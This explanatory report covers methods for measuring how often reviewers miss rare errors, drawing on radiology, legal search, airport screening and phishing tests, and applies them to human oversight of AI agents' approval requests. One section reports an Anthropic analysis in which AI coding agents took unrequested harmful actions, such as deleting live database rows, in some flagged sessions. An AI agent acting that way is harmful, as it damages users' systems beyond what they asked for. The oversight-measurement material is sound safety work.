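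Reviewers using this system rarely report serious disagreements. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a trial of one version at a Canadian practice, where reviewers reported clinically significant disagreements in 10 of 1,705 cases, or 0.6%. Earlier studies that used the same scoring found between 0.2% and 3.0%. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3.5% of cases, and that external reviews find up to ten times as many as internal ones. Some of the gap may come from different mixes of scans. Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed 46 studies of second readings and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting.

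But RADPEER also gives reviewers reasons to overlook errors. They can see the original report, and they may not want to criticise a colleague. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* points out that a reviewer may even be judging a superior. In a survey covered by Radiology Business, a trade magazine, 31% of respondents said their practices underreported significant discrepancies, while 44% said they did not. The reasons respondents gave for underreporting included fear of retribution and legal consequences.

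Reviewers also skip cases. O'Keeffe and colleagues note that radiologists under time pressure often skip the earlier scan, and that the cases they skip are probably the most complex. In the Canadian trial, software chose the cases at random, but reviewers completed only 76% of them, and one reviewer completed 26%. Some cases had no images to review. An auditor of agent approvals should therefore report how many sampled cases were not examined, since 20 skipped cases in a sample of 300 could easily contain more misses than are found in the 280 completed ones.

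Partly for these reasons, many radiologists now prefer *peer learning*, in which a team discusses instructive mistakes without scoring anyone. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* says that scored reviews very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist, and that people reported more errors after the change to peer learning. The college has announced a replacement, RADPEER QI, that will combine both approaches, according to ACR's *RADPEER* page. A company that wants both peer learning and an error rate would still need a random sample, because mistakes chosen for being instructive don't show how common mistakes are. It might get more honest answers by using that sample to score the whole queue instead of individual reviewers.

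### What a sample of discarded documents leaves out

In a lawsuit, each side must search its files for documents that the other side is entitled to see. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents that a search finds its *recall*, equivalent to a detection rate. To estimate what a search missed, they often take an *elusion* sample, a random selection of the documents the search discarded.

One such sample came from a patent dispute over neck-worn fans. According to the decision, published by FindLaw, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the whole discarded set, with a plausible range of 60 to 1,800. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If it found 5,000, its recall was about 91%, but if it found 500, it missed about half.

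Grossman and Cormack therefore warn that a low elusion rate doesn't by itself show that a search worked. If 1% of documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion rate of only 1%. Similarly, a company can't show that its reviewers catch most bad actions by reporting that only 1% of approved actions were bad. In the example of 10,000 approvals, reviewers with that rate had missed two thirds of the bad actions.

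An elusion sample can also leave out documents it should cover. In many searches, software ranks the documents, people read the most promising ones, and the rest go unread. Lawyers often sample only the unread documents, so the sample can't include relevant ones that people read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which estimated recall is 76% when the sample covers only the unread documents, but 37% when it also covers the documents that people read.

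The gap can be as large in practice. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes a comparison, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, of two ways of searching about 45,000 documents. One was a conventional search by software and a team of 24 people. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team's recall was 100% when estimated from its elusion sample, but 64% when estimated from a random sample of the whole collection. The ACEDS article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but judges have reached similar conclusions, rejecting plans to rely on elusion samples alone in large cases over Uber and over insulin prices.

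An agent's action may run because a person approved it, a user's rule allowed it, or an automated check let it through. Re-checking a sample from only one of these groups doesn't measure what was missed in the others. For example, an auditor who samples only the actions people approved won't find bad actions that never reached a person, and a sample of only what the automated check allowed gives no information about the human reviewers.

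Grossman and Cormack's model plan samples 400 documents that the search identified as relevant, 400 that people rejected and 1,600 that software excluded. The last sample is the largest because relevant documents are rarest in that group. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, the upper confidence limit for the true share is 0.23%. The rule of three would give 0.19%, but they use a slightly more cautious interval.

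### When the second reviewer is wrong

All these calculations treat the second reviewer's judgement as correct, but competent reviewers often disagree. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams search the same documents, each typically finds no more than about 70% of the documents the other considers relevant. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which specialists re-examined 25 radiology cases that RADPEER reviewers had scored as significant errors. The specialists agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

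People would probably agree more about a command that deletes someone's home directory than about whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit. They might still disagree about whether "clean up old branches" authorised an agent to delete branches on a shared server. The person who gave the instruction can often settle it. Grossman and Cormack suggest another solution, which is to have two independent teams judge the same sample. One team's answers are treated as correct, and the other team's score against them shows how well careful people do. If the original reviewers score as well as that second team, they did about as well as one could expect.

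When bad actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can lead the second reviewer to flag more good approvals than bad ones. Suppose 1% of approvals are bad, and the second reviewer recognises 80% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. They would flag about 1.8% of approvals, and more than half of those would be harmless. The company would estimate 179 misses instead of 100, and a detection rate of 22% instead of 33%.

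A third person could re-examine every action that the second reviewer judged bad. This would remove most false alarms with little extra work, but it would not find the bad actions that the second reviewer also missed. The resulting estimates, 80 misses and a detection rate of 38%, would therefore make the original reviewers look better than they were.

Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, simulated 100 radiologists who misjudged 17% of scans, and compared several ways to handle second readers' own mistakes. With a single, imperfect second reader, the measured error rate was typically 9.4 percentage points too high. Using the majority view of three readers cut this to 2.9 points, but each radiologist then had only 30 scans reviewed instead of 90, so the estimates for individual radiologists varied widely. In the best practical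 method, three readers examined 300 scans to learn how often readers disagree, and this rate was used to correct single readings of the rest, which reduced the typical error to 0.6 points. But half of the simulated scans showed disease, so the method may work less well where only one approval in a hundred is bad.

A second reviewer, like the auditor of Gina's approval, should not know what happened afterwards, to avoid hindsight bias. It also helps to ask them for two judgements. They first see exactly what the original reviewer saw and decide whether to approve the action. They then learn the other facts that were true at the time, such as who owned the job the agent wanted to cancel, and decide whether the action was bad. The second judgement goes into the detection rate, while the first shows whether an attentive person could have spotted the problem from the request alone.

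### Using an AI model as the second reviewer

A model could judge all 10,000 approvals instead of 300. If it were as accurate as the second reviewer above, it would flag 179, and people could check those and confirm that 80 were bad. They would also need to check a random sample of the 9,821 that the model passed. If they sampled 300 and found no bad ones, there could still be up to 98 bad approvals among the 9,821, so the detection rate would be between about 22% and 38%. That range is much narrower than people could get from 300 checks without the model.

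The sample of unflagged approvals is essential because a model may miss the same problems the original reviewers missed. For example, a reassuring description that misled the person who approved a command may also mislead the model.

The people who check the model's work should also give their own verdict before they read its reasoning. In the Redgrave study, an expert judged 1,000 documents without seeing any other verdict and marked 73 as relevant. He later read an AI model's arguments about documents he had marked irrelevant, changed his mind about ten and called six more borderline. Cameron points out that either the expert had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents or the model's arguments had led him to make mistakes. No independent expert checked which was true, and no one tested whether the model's arguments could also change his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

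### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has used a model to grade real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sample was not random, because it included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The model scored how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

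When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of sessions contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. In automatic mode, where a classifier checks actions instead, 2.4% did. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged as well as on how much harm occurred. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus enough harmless ones to bring the totals to 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Real flagging might also have the opposite bias and hide part of a true difference.

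Automatic mode was optional at the time, so people who chose it may have had different tasks or more experience than other users. Accounts that share their data may not be typical, and the model's grades could contain the kinds of errors described above.

To estimate the detection rate of human reviewers, Anthropic would need to sample individual approvals at random and also count the bad actions that users refused. Even a perfect comparison of sessions would not give this rate, because a session can contain hundreds of approvals, and a harmful action in a manual session may have run without a prompt under a rule the user wrote earlier. Because bad actions are rare, the sample of approvals would have to be large. Seeded test items avoid this problem because the tester decides how many bad requests each reviewer sees.

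## How does threat image projection work, and does it keep screeners alert?

Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so an airport could wait decades to learn whether a particular screener would notice one. Threat image projection (TIP) adds pictures of bombs and weapons to the X-ray images that screeners inspect, which lets airports measure how well each screener detects threats. Airports also hope that regularly finding something will keep screeners alert, but the evidence for this is weaker.

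### What happens at the checkpoint

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked on cabin baggage at a European airport:

1. The software draws on a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of threat items. More than half show bombs, and the rest show guns, knives and other prohibited items.
2. As passengers' bags go through the machine, the software picks some at random and adds a threat item at a random position in the image. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The rate here was 2.9%.
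3. The screener knows that TIP is running but not which images it has altered. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. The system immediately shows whether it had added an item. A message also appears if the screener fails to spot a projected item in time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.
5. If the system had added an item, the screener inspects the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
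6. The software records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, usually every six months.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. At many airports, these screeners must also pass an X-ray interpretation test before they can resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

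Projecting a threat item into the image of a real bag suits cabin baggage because the screener sits beside the machine and would notice if the bag on the screen were not on the belt. Screeners of checked baggage may work out of sight of the bags, so some of their systems show whole prepared images instead. An airport can inspect these images in advance and discard any that look wrong. It can also include images of harmless bags to measure how often a screener raises a false alarm.

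The cabin system in Buser and colleagues' study could not measure false alarms. It kept only a total for rejected bags that had no projected item, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. A cabin screener's score is therefore a hit rate without a false alarm rate. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) explains that a hit rate depends on readiness to report a threat as well as on skill. Ana and Carla, the two invented reviewers with the same d′, would therefore get different TIP scores, 80% and 95%.

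### How many test images does a score need?

From July 2015 to June 2019, the airport's TIP systems recorded 1,199,838 responses from 728 screeners. At a rate of 2.9%, the screeners must have inspected roughly 41 million images.

Some projected items are much harder to see than others, so a screener who happens to get easy ones will look better than an equally skilled colleague. *Reliability* measures how far differences in scores reflect lasting differences between people instead of luck:

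reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between screeners, and 30% from chance.

Nobody can observe true scores, so Buser and colleagues split each screener's record in two. They paired consecutive TIP events and randomly put one from each pair into each half, so that both halves covered the same period. The correlation between the two hit rates across screeners estimates the reliability of a record of that length. They repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

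Longer records are more reliable because luck evens out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

In this airport's data, a score based on 25 projected items had an average reliability of about 0.32. With five times as many items, the formula gives (5 × 0.32) / (1 + 4 × 0.32), or 0.70.

It was not obvious that the formula would work for TIP. It assumes a stable skill and interchangeable test items, whereas every TIP image is different, airports update their libraries, and screeners may improve or decline within six months. Buser and colleagues therefore compared its predictions with the reliabilities they measured for records of different lengths, and the two matched closely. They then calculated how many projected items each screener would need to see:

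| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight | Bags to inspect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 | 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 | 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 | 16,600 |

The last column follows from the 2.9% rate. Each further step in reliability takes more additional items than the one before. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 89 more items on average, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes another 267.

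Buser and colleagues cite a common standard under which a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, such as screeners using old and new equipment. Decisions about individuals require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. For example, if an airport retrained the lowest-scoring tenth of its screeners and scores followed a bell curve, only about 60% of the people it picked would truly belong to the weakest tenth at a reliability of 0.7, compared with about 77% at 0.9.

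Screeners saw an average of 345 projected items per half-year, enough for a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 in most periods. In the last half-year, however, more than half of the screeners saw too few even for 0.7, and none saw the 728 needed for 0.9. This was partly because more of them were working part-time in other areas or on machines outside the study.

### Why high scores made the test less informative

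The number of items needed doubled because screeners' scores rose. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first five half-years and then climbed further. As more screeners approached 100%, their scores bunched together, which test researchers call a *ceiling effect*.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 150 projected items per screener would then give a reliability of 0.7. If the average rose to 93% and the standard deviation fell to 2.5 points, the same reliability would take about 240 items. More items would be needed because the differences between screeners shrink by more than the error in each screener's score.

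Low reliability doesn't always mean that a score is inaccurate. If every screener's true hit rate were 95%, reliability would be zero however many items they saw, because all the differences between their scores would come from luck. The margin of error is more useful to a manager who wants to know whether a screener is good enough, rather than how they rank. If a screener finds 100 of 125 projected items, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 86%.

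Hit rates may have risen because the screeners improved, through experience, training or better selection. The screeners may also have learned to recognise the images in the library. The airport had one library for each of two types of X-ray machine. Together the libraries held about 500 threat items, each shown in four images taken from different angles. A screener who saw 345 projections every half-year would have seen each item that stayed in the library five or six times over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

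According to Buser and colleagues, an earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' scores on odd and even days and found a reliability above 0.7 for checked baggage but no higher than 0.58 for cabin baggage. Ceiling effects may also explain the low cabin figure, because cabin screeners had very high hit rates, which left little room for differences between them. The checked-baggage system also used whole prepared images, which airports can vet for quality.

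Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for each half of a record containing only half of the items. With the Spearman–Brown correction, their best cabin figure of 0.58 would rise to 0.73 for the full record. Like the later study, they advise combining enough data before judging anyone and using a large library of items that represent the real threats.

### Do the scores predict who finds real items?

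*Validity* is the extent to which a score reflects the performance it is supposed to measure. A reliable score can still lack validity. If screeners spotted projected items only because they looked fake, their scores would be consistent across repeated measurements but wouldn't show how well they detect real bombs.

Buser and colleagues tested it by comparing TIP scores with covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. They used only tests where the item was in X-rayed baggage. They give both 1,184 and 1,194 as the number of tests, and both 468 and 474 as the number of screeners. The lower figures fit their average of 2.53 tests per screener. Their counts by item type add up to 1,483, so that breakdown is unreliable.

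Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher TIP hit rates did better. Each standard deviation above the average TIP hit rate was associated with 46% higher odds of finding the item. (The paper's text gives 48%, but 46% matches the statistical model in its table.) If a screener with an average TIP hit rate found 79% of real items, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85%, and one a standard deviation below would find about 72%.

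An earlier comparison by Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe in 2017 was inconclusive. Buser and colleagues report that it found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one dataset, and none in another. That correlation means one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Covert tests are scarce, and luck in a handful of pass-or-fail results can hide much of a true relationship. The newer study had enough tests in total to detect a relationship, but two or three per person are far too few to grade individuals.

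The relationship between the two scores may partly reflect readiness to stop a bag rather than skill. A screener who calls for a search at the slightest suspicion will find more projected items and more real ones, and without false alarm rates, nobody can tell how much each factor contributes. "Predict" is also too strong a word, because the TIP scores came from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before. The auditors discussed the outcome with the screener, who may have worked differently afterwards.

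Detection depended more on how well the auditor hid the item than on which screener was looking. For a gun at the main category of checkpoint, the model implies that a screener with an average TIP score would find 82% of the easiest items, 61% of those of medium difficulty and 35% of the hardest. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, because the quality control team reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the result, and an item that someone has just missed can easily seem harder.

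Screeners found projected items more often than real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners with one another, or one year with the next.

### Test images that look wrong

One possible reason for the gap is that some projected items are recognizably fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 TIP images. They judged that 24% contained a visible fault, or *artifact*, such as a threat item that seemed to pass through a solid object like the heel of a shoe, or one that lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They also considered 26% of the images implausible because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way, such as a gun on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems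 affected 34% of the images.

Most of the bad images showed loose belongings in a tray. Of all the tray images, 65% had an artifact or an implausible scenario, compared with 8% of images in which the software had put the threat inside a bag.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) asked 83 other screeners to search the same 600 images, with and without the projected item, to test whether the faults made threats easier to find. Items at an odd angle were easier to detect, probably because people notice a mismatched orientation before they identify the object. Items that passed through other objects were no easier to detect, probably because a screener has to recognise both objects before noticing that they overlap impossibly, and by then has already found the threat.

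The overall effect was small. The researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without the misaligned items. Only about one image in six contained a misaligned item, yet screeners detected 88% of projected items, so they must have found most of them without relying on misalignment.

Projecting items into nearly empty bags and trays distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out those images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Someone smuggling a bomb would probably choose a cluttered bag, but the software picks bags at random. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting fewer items into nearly empty trays, which would make the images harder and more realistic. Their estimates come from images the airport's system happened to generate, so they depend on assumptions about which image features affect which others.

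### Do inserted threats make people miss less?

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%. Radiologists also missed 30% of breast cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where they were common.

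TIP is supposed to counteract this *prevalence effect* by making threats less rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the best summary of the research, reviews 29 publications. It found that people were much less ready to report a target when targets were rare than when about half of the images contained one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which suggests that the average is somewhat inflated. People's ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by d′, did not change reliably.

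Psychologists had found much the same in older studies of watchkeeping, where someone monitors a display or listens for a faint signal over a long period. Caruso and colleagues report that Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed in the 1960s that signal frequency affects how willing people are to report signals, but not how well they detect them. In another experiment, increasing the frequency of signals during a session made people more willing to respond and reduced the usual decline in performance.

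These findings suggest that adding threats should make screeners stop more bags, but TIP adds very few. It raises the share of bags with a threat from almost nothing to about 3%, which is still low by the standards of most experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, where low prevalence meant 2% to 5%. TIP probably helps, because people become steadily more willing to report a target as prevalence rises. But few experiments have examined rates below 1%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and people still miss far more targets at 3% than at 50%.

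Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a much more intensive version in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, their experiments covered seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Most did not help. The most effective was to insert short bursts of images in which targets were common. As Chen and Howe describe it, participants searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, in which half the images had a target and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

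The bursts made up 400 of the 1,400 images, or 29%. They contained 200 targets, used to improve detection of 20 others. Screeners at an airport that copied the method would spend more than a quarter of their time on fake images.

The inserted items also have to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe report that in another of these experiments, people who were looking for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Inserting images of bombs may therefore do little to help screeners find knives.

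Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less ready to report rare targets when they received feedback after every image. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people how rare targets are. Wolfe's bursts were different because half of the images had a target. TIP falls somewhere between the two. It gives no message when a screener correctly clears a harmless bag, but a screener who knows that the system reports every missed item can take the lack of a message as confirmation.

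### Better discrimination or more readiness to stop a bag?

Inserted targets can raise the hit rate because people become better at recognising threats, which increases d′, or just because they stop more bags. The first experiment with bursts of targets raised both hits and false alarms and left d′ roughly unchanged. Two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of laboratory staff who examine cervical smears, found that bursts also increased d′.

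Chen and Howe expected continuous insertion to work better than bursts, and tested it as a replacement for having two people read each breast scan. They compared two arrangements with the same workload. In one, two people independently searched each image and a third settled disagreements, as a screening service in Australia does. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants were young adults, not radiologists, and they knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

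In the first experiment, people searched for a faint letter T against a noisy background. Inserted targets probably increased both hits and false alarms, and the evidence for better discrimination was weak. In the second, people searched for blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits and false alarms both rose, and discrimination (d′) was about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend the method for a clinical trial. But only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and the comparison was with double reading, so one person with inserted targets did about as well as two people without them.

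Inserting targets also made people search for longer in the Ts experiment. They took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without inserted targets. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report eye-tracking evidence that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A leading theory, summarised by Caruso and colleagues, holds that searchers have two thresholds: how much evidence they need before they call an object a target, and how long they search before they give up, which affects how much scrutiny an image gets.

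d′ can stay unchanged despite this extra searching, because the usual formula assumes that threats and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser argues that this assumption fails for baggage, where images with threats vary more, and prefers dₐ, a measure that allows for the difference. Given the ratio of spreads that Buser reports, if a screener only became more willing to stop bags, their hit rate might rise from 70% to 81% and their false alarm rate from 5% to 15%. The ordinary d′ would fall from about 2.2 to 1.9, even though the screener was no worse at telling threats from harmless bags.

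More thorough searching, by contrast, raises d′. Suppose that a proper examination catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags, and that a screener clears every bag they do not examine. If they examine 90% of bags instead of 60%, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.3. A screener who both searched more and became readier to stop bags could therefore have the same d′ as before. The two studies in which bursts increased d′ are also more persuasive because greater readiness alone would probably have lowered it.

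Even if screeners only became readier to flag bags, they would stop more threats. They would also order more needless searches, which an airport may accept if each takes a few minutes and a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. A similar change in people reviewing an AI agent's approval requests would lead them to refuse more acceptable actions.

### How long the effect lasts

Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. At a rate of 2.9%, TIP adds an item to about one bag in 34, so a screener sees the next one about when a burst's effect would have faded. But a single projected item probably has a weaker effect than a burst of about 20 targets in quick succession. Airports run TIP continuously, so nobody has to restart it, but the experiments were too short to show whether screeners would still respond to it after years.

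Screeners' performance over a single shift is less worrying than the older watchkeeping studies might suggest. The European Union limits continuous screening to 20 minutes. For the thesis, Buser tested screeners in a laboratory for an hour. They maintained their ability to detect threats whether or not they took breaks, but their readiness to report a threat changed over time. In a four-month field study at an airport, hit rates fell during sessions of up to an hour only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Neither result shows that TIP kept screeners alert, since that would require comparing similar screeners with and without it.

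### When the system says there is no test

TIP could make screeners less careful about real threats. Suppose one bag in a million contained a real bomb. At a rate of 2.9%, screeners would see 29,000 projected items for every real bomb, so a screener who saw a weapon on the screen would almost always be right to expect a test. Buser and colleagues cite Schwaninger's 2009 warning that screeners who see threats only through TIP may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected item.

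The procedure gives some protection, because staff must still search a bag if the screener raises an alarm and the system has added nothing. But someone who believes the danger has passed may search less thoroughly, and TIP does not measure hand searches. Similarly, a screener who correctly identifies a projected item has to inspect the same bag again, and may only glance at the remaining contents after just passing the test.

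Neither Buser and colleagues nor the other TIP studies described here measured how often this happens. An airport could investigate by having auditors carry real items in bags that also receive a projected one, then checking whether screeners find the real item after the projected one disappears. Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running frequent covert tests alongside TIP, because the tests make screeners expect real threats and cover hand searches and pat-downs.

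## What have fake phishing emails shown about testing staff covertly?

In a phishing email, a criminal poses as a trustworthy sender, such as a bank or a manager, to get people to click a dangerous link or give away a password. Many employers test their staff with harmless imitations. They record who clicks the link and who reports the email to the security team, and they usually show a training page to anyone who clicks. On UC Santa Cruz's page, *OOPS! You Clicked on a Simulated Phishing Email!*, for example, people learn that a real attack could have exposed their computer to ransomware.

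A simulated phishing email is much like a seeded approval request, but it tests office workers who are reading email to get other work done. Airport screeners, by contrast, are on duty to look for weapons. A developer who answers an agent's requests between other tasks is probably closer to the office worker, and someone who staffs an approval queue is closer to the screener.

Phishing results are harder to interpret because people can also ignore an email, while an approval request usually holds up the agent until someone answers.

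### Most people neither click nor report

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a company with more than 56,000 staff. The company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The employees knew that the company ran such exercises but not that a study was under way. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails and reported 9.4%.

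In at least 85% of cases, the employee neither fell for the test email nor reported it. Some of these employees must have recognised the fraud and deleted the email, while others never opened it or had no time for it. So staff could have detected as few as 9% of the test emails or as many as 94%.

Many people may never see the test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at a research university. Staff opened only 35% of the emails in the campaigns that tracked opening, though tracking is imperfect because it relies on a hidden image that some email programs block.

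Even a click is ambiguous, because some people follow a link to inspect the website before deciding whether to trust it. Lain and colleagues therefore also counted "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password, which followed 73% of clicks. The true share is probably lower, because the company did not check whether the passwords were real. It also could not detect people who opened the attachments in three of the eight emails but went no further.

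### The lure decides the click rate

The best evidence on how much the email itself matters comes from UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees there through eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The centre used ten emails and randomly assigned employees to receive them in different orders.

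| Subject of the test email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Holiday policy | 30.8% |

A manager who sent the holiday email in January and the password email in August would see the click rate fall by 94%, even if nobody had learned anything. Click rates from different employers are just as hard to compare.

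NIST (2023), the US government's standards agency, publishes a guide to its Phish Scale, which rates how hard a test email is to spot. A rater first counts the *cues* that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious web address. The rater then scores *premise alignment*, or how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. A fake invoice fits an accountant's work better than a nurse's. An email with few cues and a well-aligned premise is rated hard to spot.

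*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the scale at an American financial technology firm. Members of the firm's security team rated 19 emails, and each of 12,511 employees received one at random. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The scale therefore distinguishes hard emails well but barely separates easy from medium. Its cues may also become less useful, because language models can write phishing emails without the usual mistakes.

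Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target click rate of, say, 2% could reach it by sending phishing emails that are easy to spot. A manager could inflate reviewers' detection rates in the same way by planting only obviously harmful commands such as `rm -rf ~/`.

### False clicks and familiar tests

Security software often follows the links in an email to check them, and the testing system may record this as an employee's click. At UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting let Microsoft's software do this during two early months, so Ho and colleagues discarded every click that came from a Microsoft network. In two other months, Microsoft's filters quarantined nearly all the test emails meant for one group of employees. The researchers excluded those groups because employees who never received the emails would have been counted as resisting them.

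Rozema and Davis could not rule out false clicks and argued that their large sample reduced the problem. A large sample averages out random errors but not consistent ones. If software followed 3% of the links that staff left alone, the click rate would be nearly three percentage points too high however many emails the firm sent. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups would be less distorted, because the software would affect all of them, but individual employees could be blamed for clicks they never made.

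Staff may also learn what the tests look like, or hear about them from a colleague. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme whose organisers split employees into 30 groups to make it harder for them to warn one another. Each employee received at most ten test emails in the year, all different.

The large study by Lain and colleagues shows how employees can learn to recognize a test. The company added a warning to some of the test emails, and a short one cut clicks by 64%. But it never added these warnings to genuine emails that its filters found suspicious, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. We can't tell from the log, because a report looks the same whether the employee suspected a real fraud or a test.

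### Are reports a better measure?

A report is better evidence of detection than the absence of a click, because an employee who reports an email must have noticed something. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues therefore offered some staff a box of chocolates for reporting test emails, but the offer had no observable benefit.

Reports can also stop a real attack. In the 15-month study, about 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, and staff kept reporting at a steady rate throughout. In the last five months, their reports of real phishing led the researchers to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. At the financial technology firm, 17 of the test emails were both clicked and reported, and nine of those were reported before anyone clicked.

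One employee who spots a phishing email can warn thousands of others. Approval requests offer less of this shared protection because they often go to a single reviewer, and the action runs as soon as that person approves it.

Reporting rates also have flaws. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the test emails, compared with 8% for those who mostly used one specialised program. Some people delete a suspicious email or phone the help desk instead of pressing the report button. Others report emails that aren't phishing. Of the 7,191 emails that staff reported apart from the tests, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Lain and colleagues did not count the harmless emails that staff did not report, so they could not calculate a false alarm rate.

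### How much one click says about a person

In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Clicking on one test therefore helps predict whether a person will click on the next, but four out of five clickers did not.

These figures imply a correlation of about 0.11 between employees' results on one test and the next. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an employer would have to send each person about 20 emails to reach a reliability of 0.7, and more than 30 to reach the 0.8 needed to judge individuals. At one email a month, reaching 0.8 would take over two and a half years.

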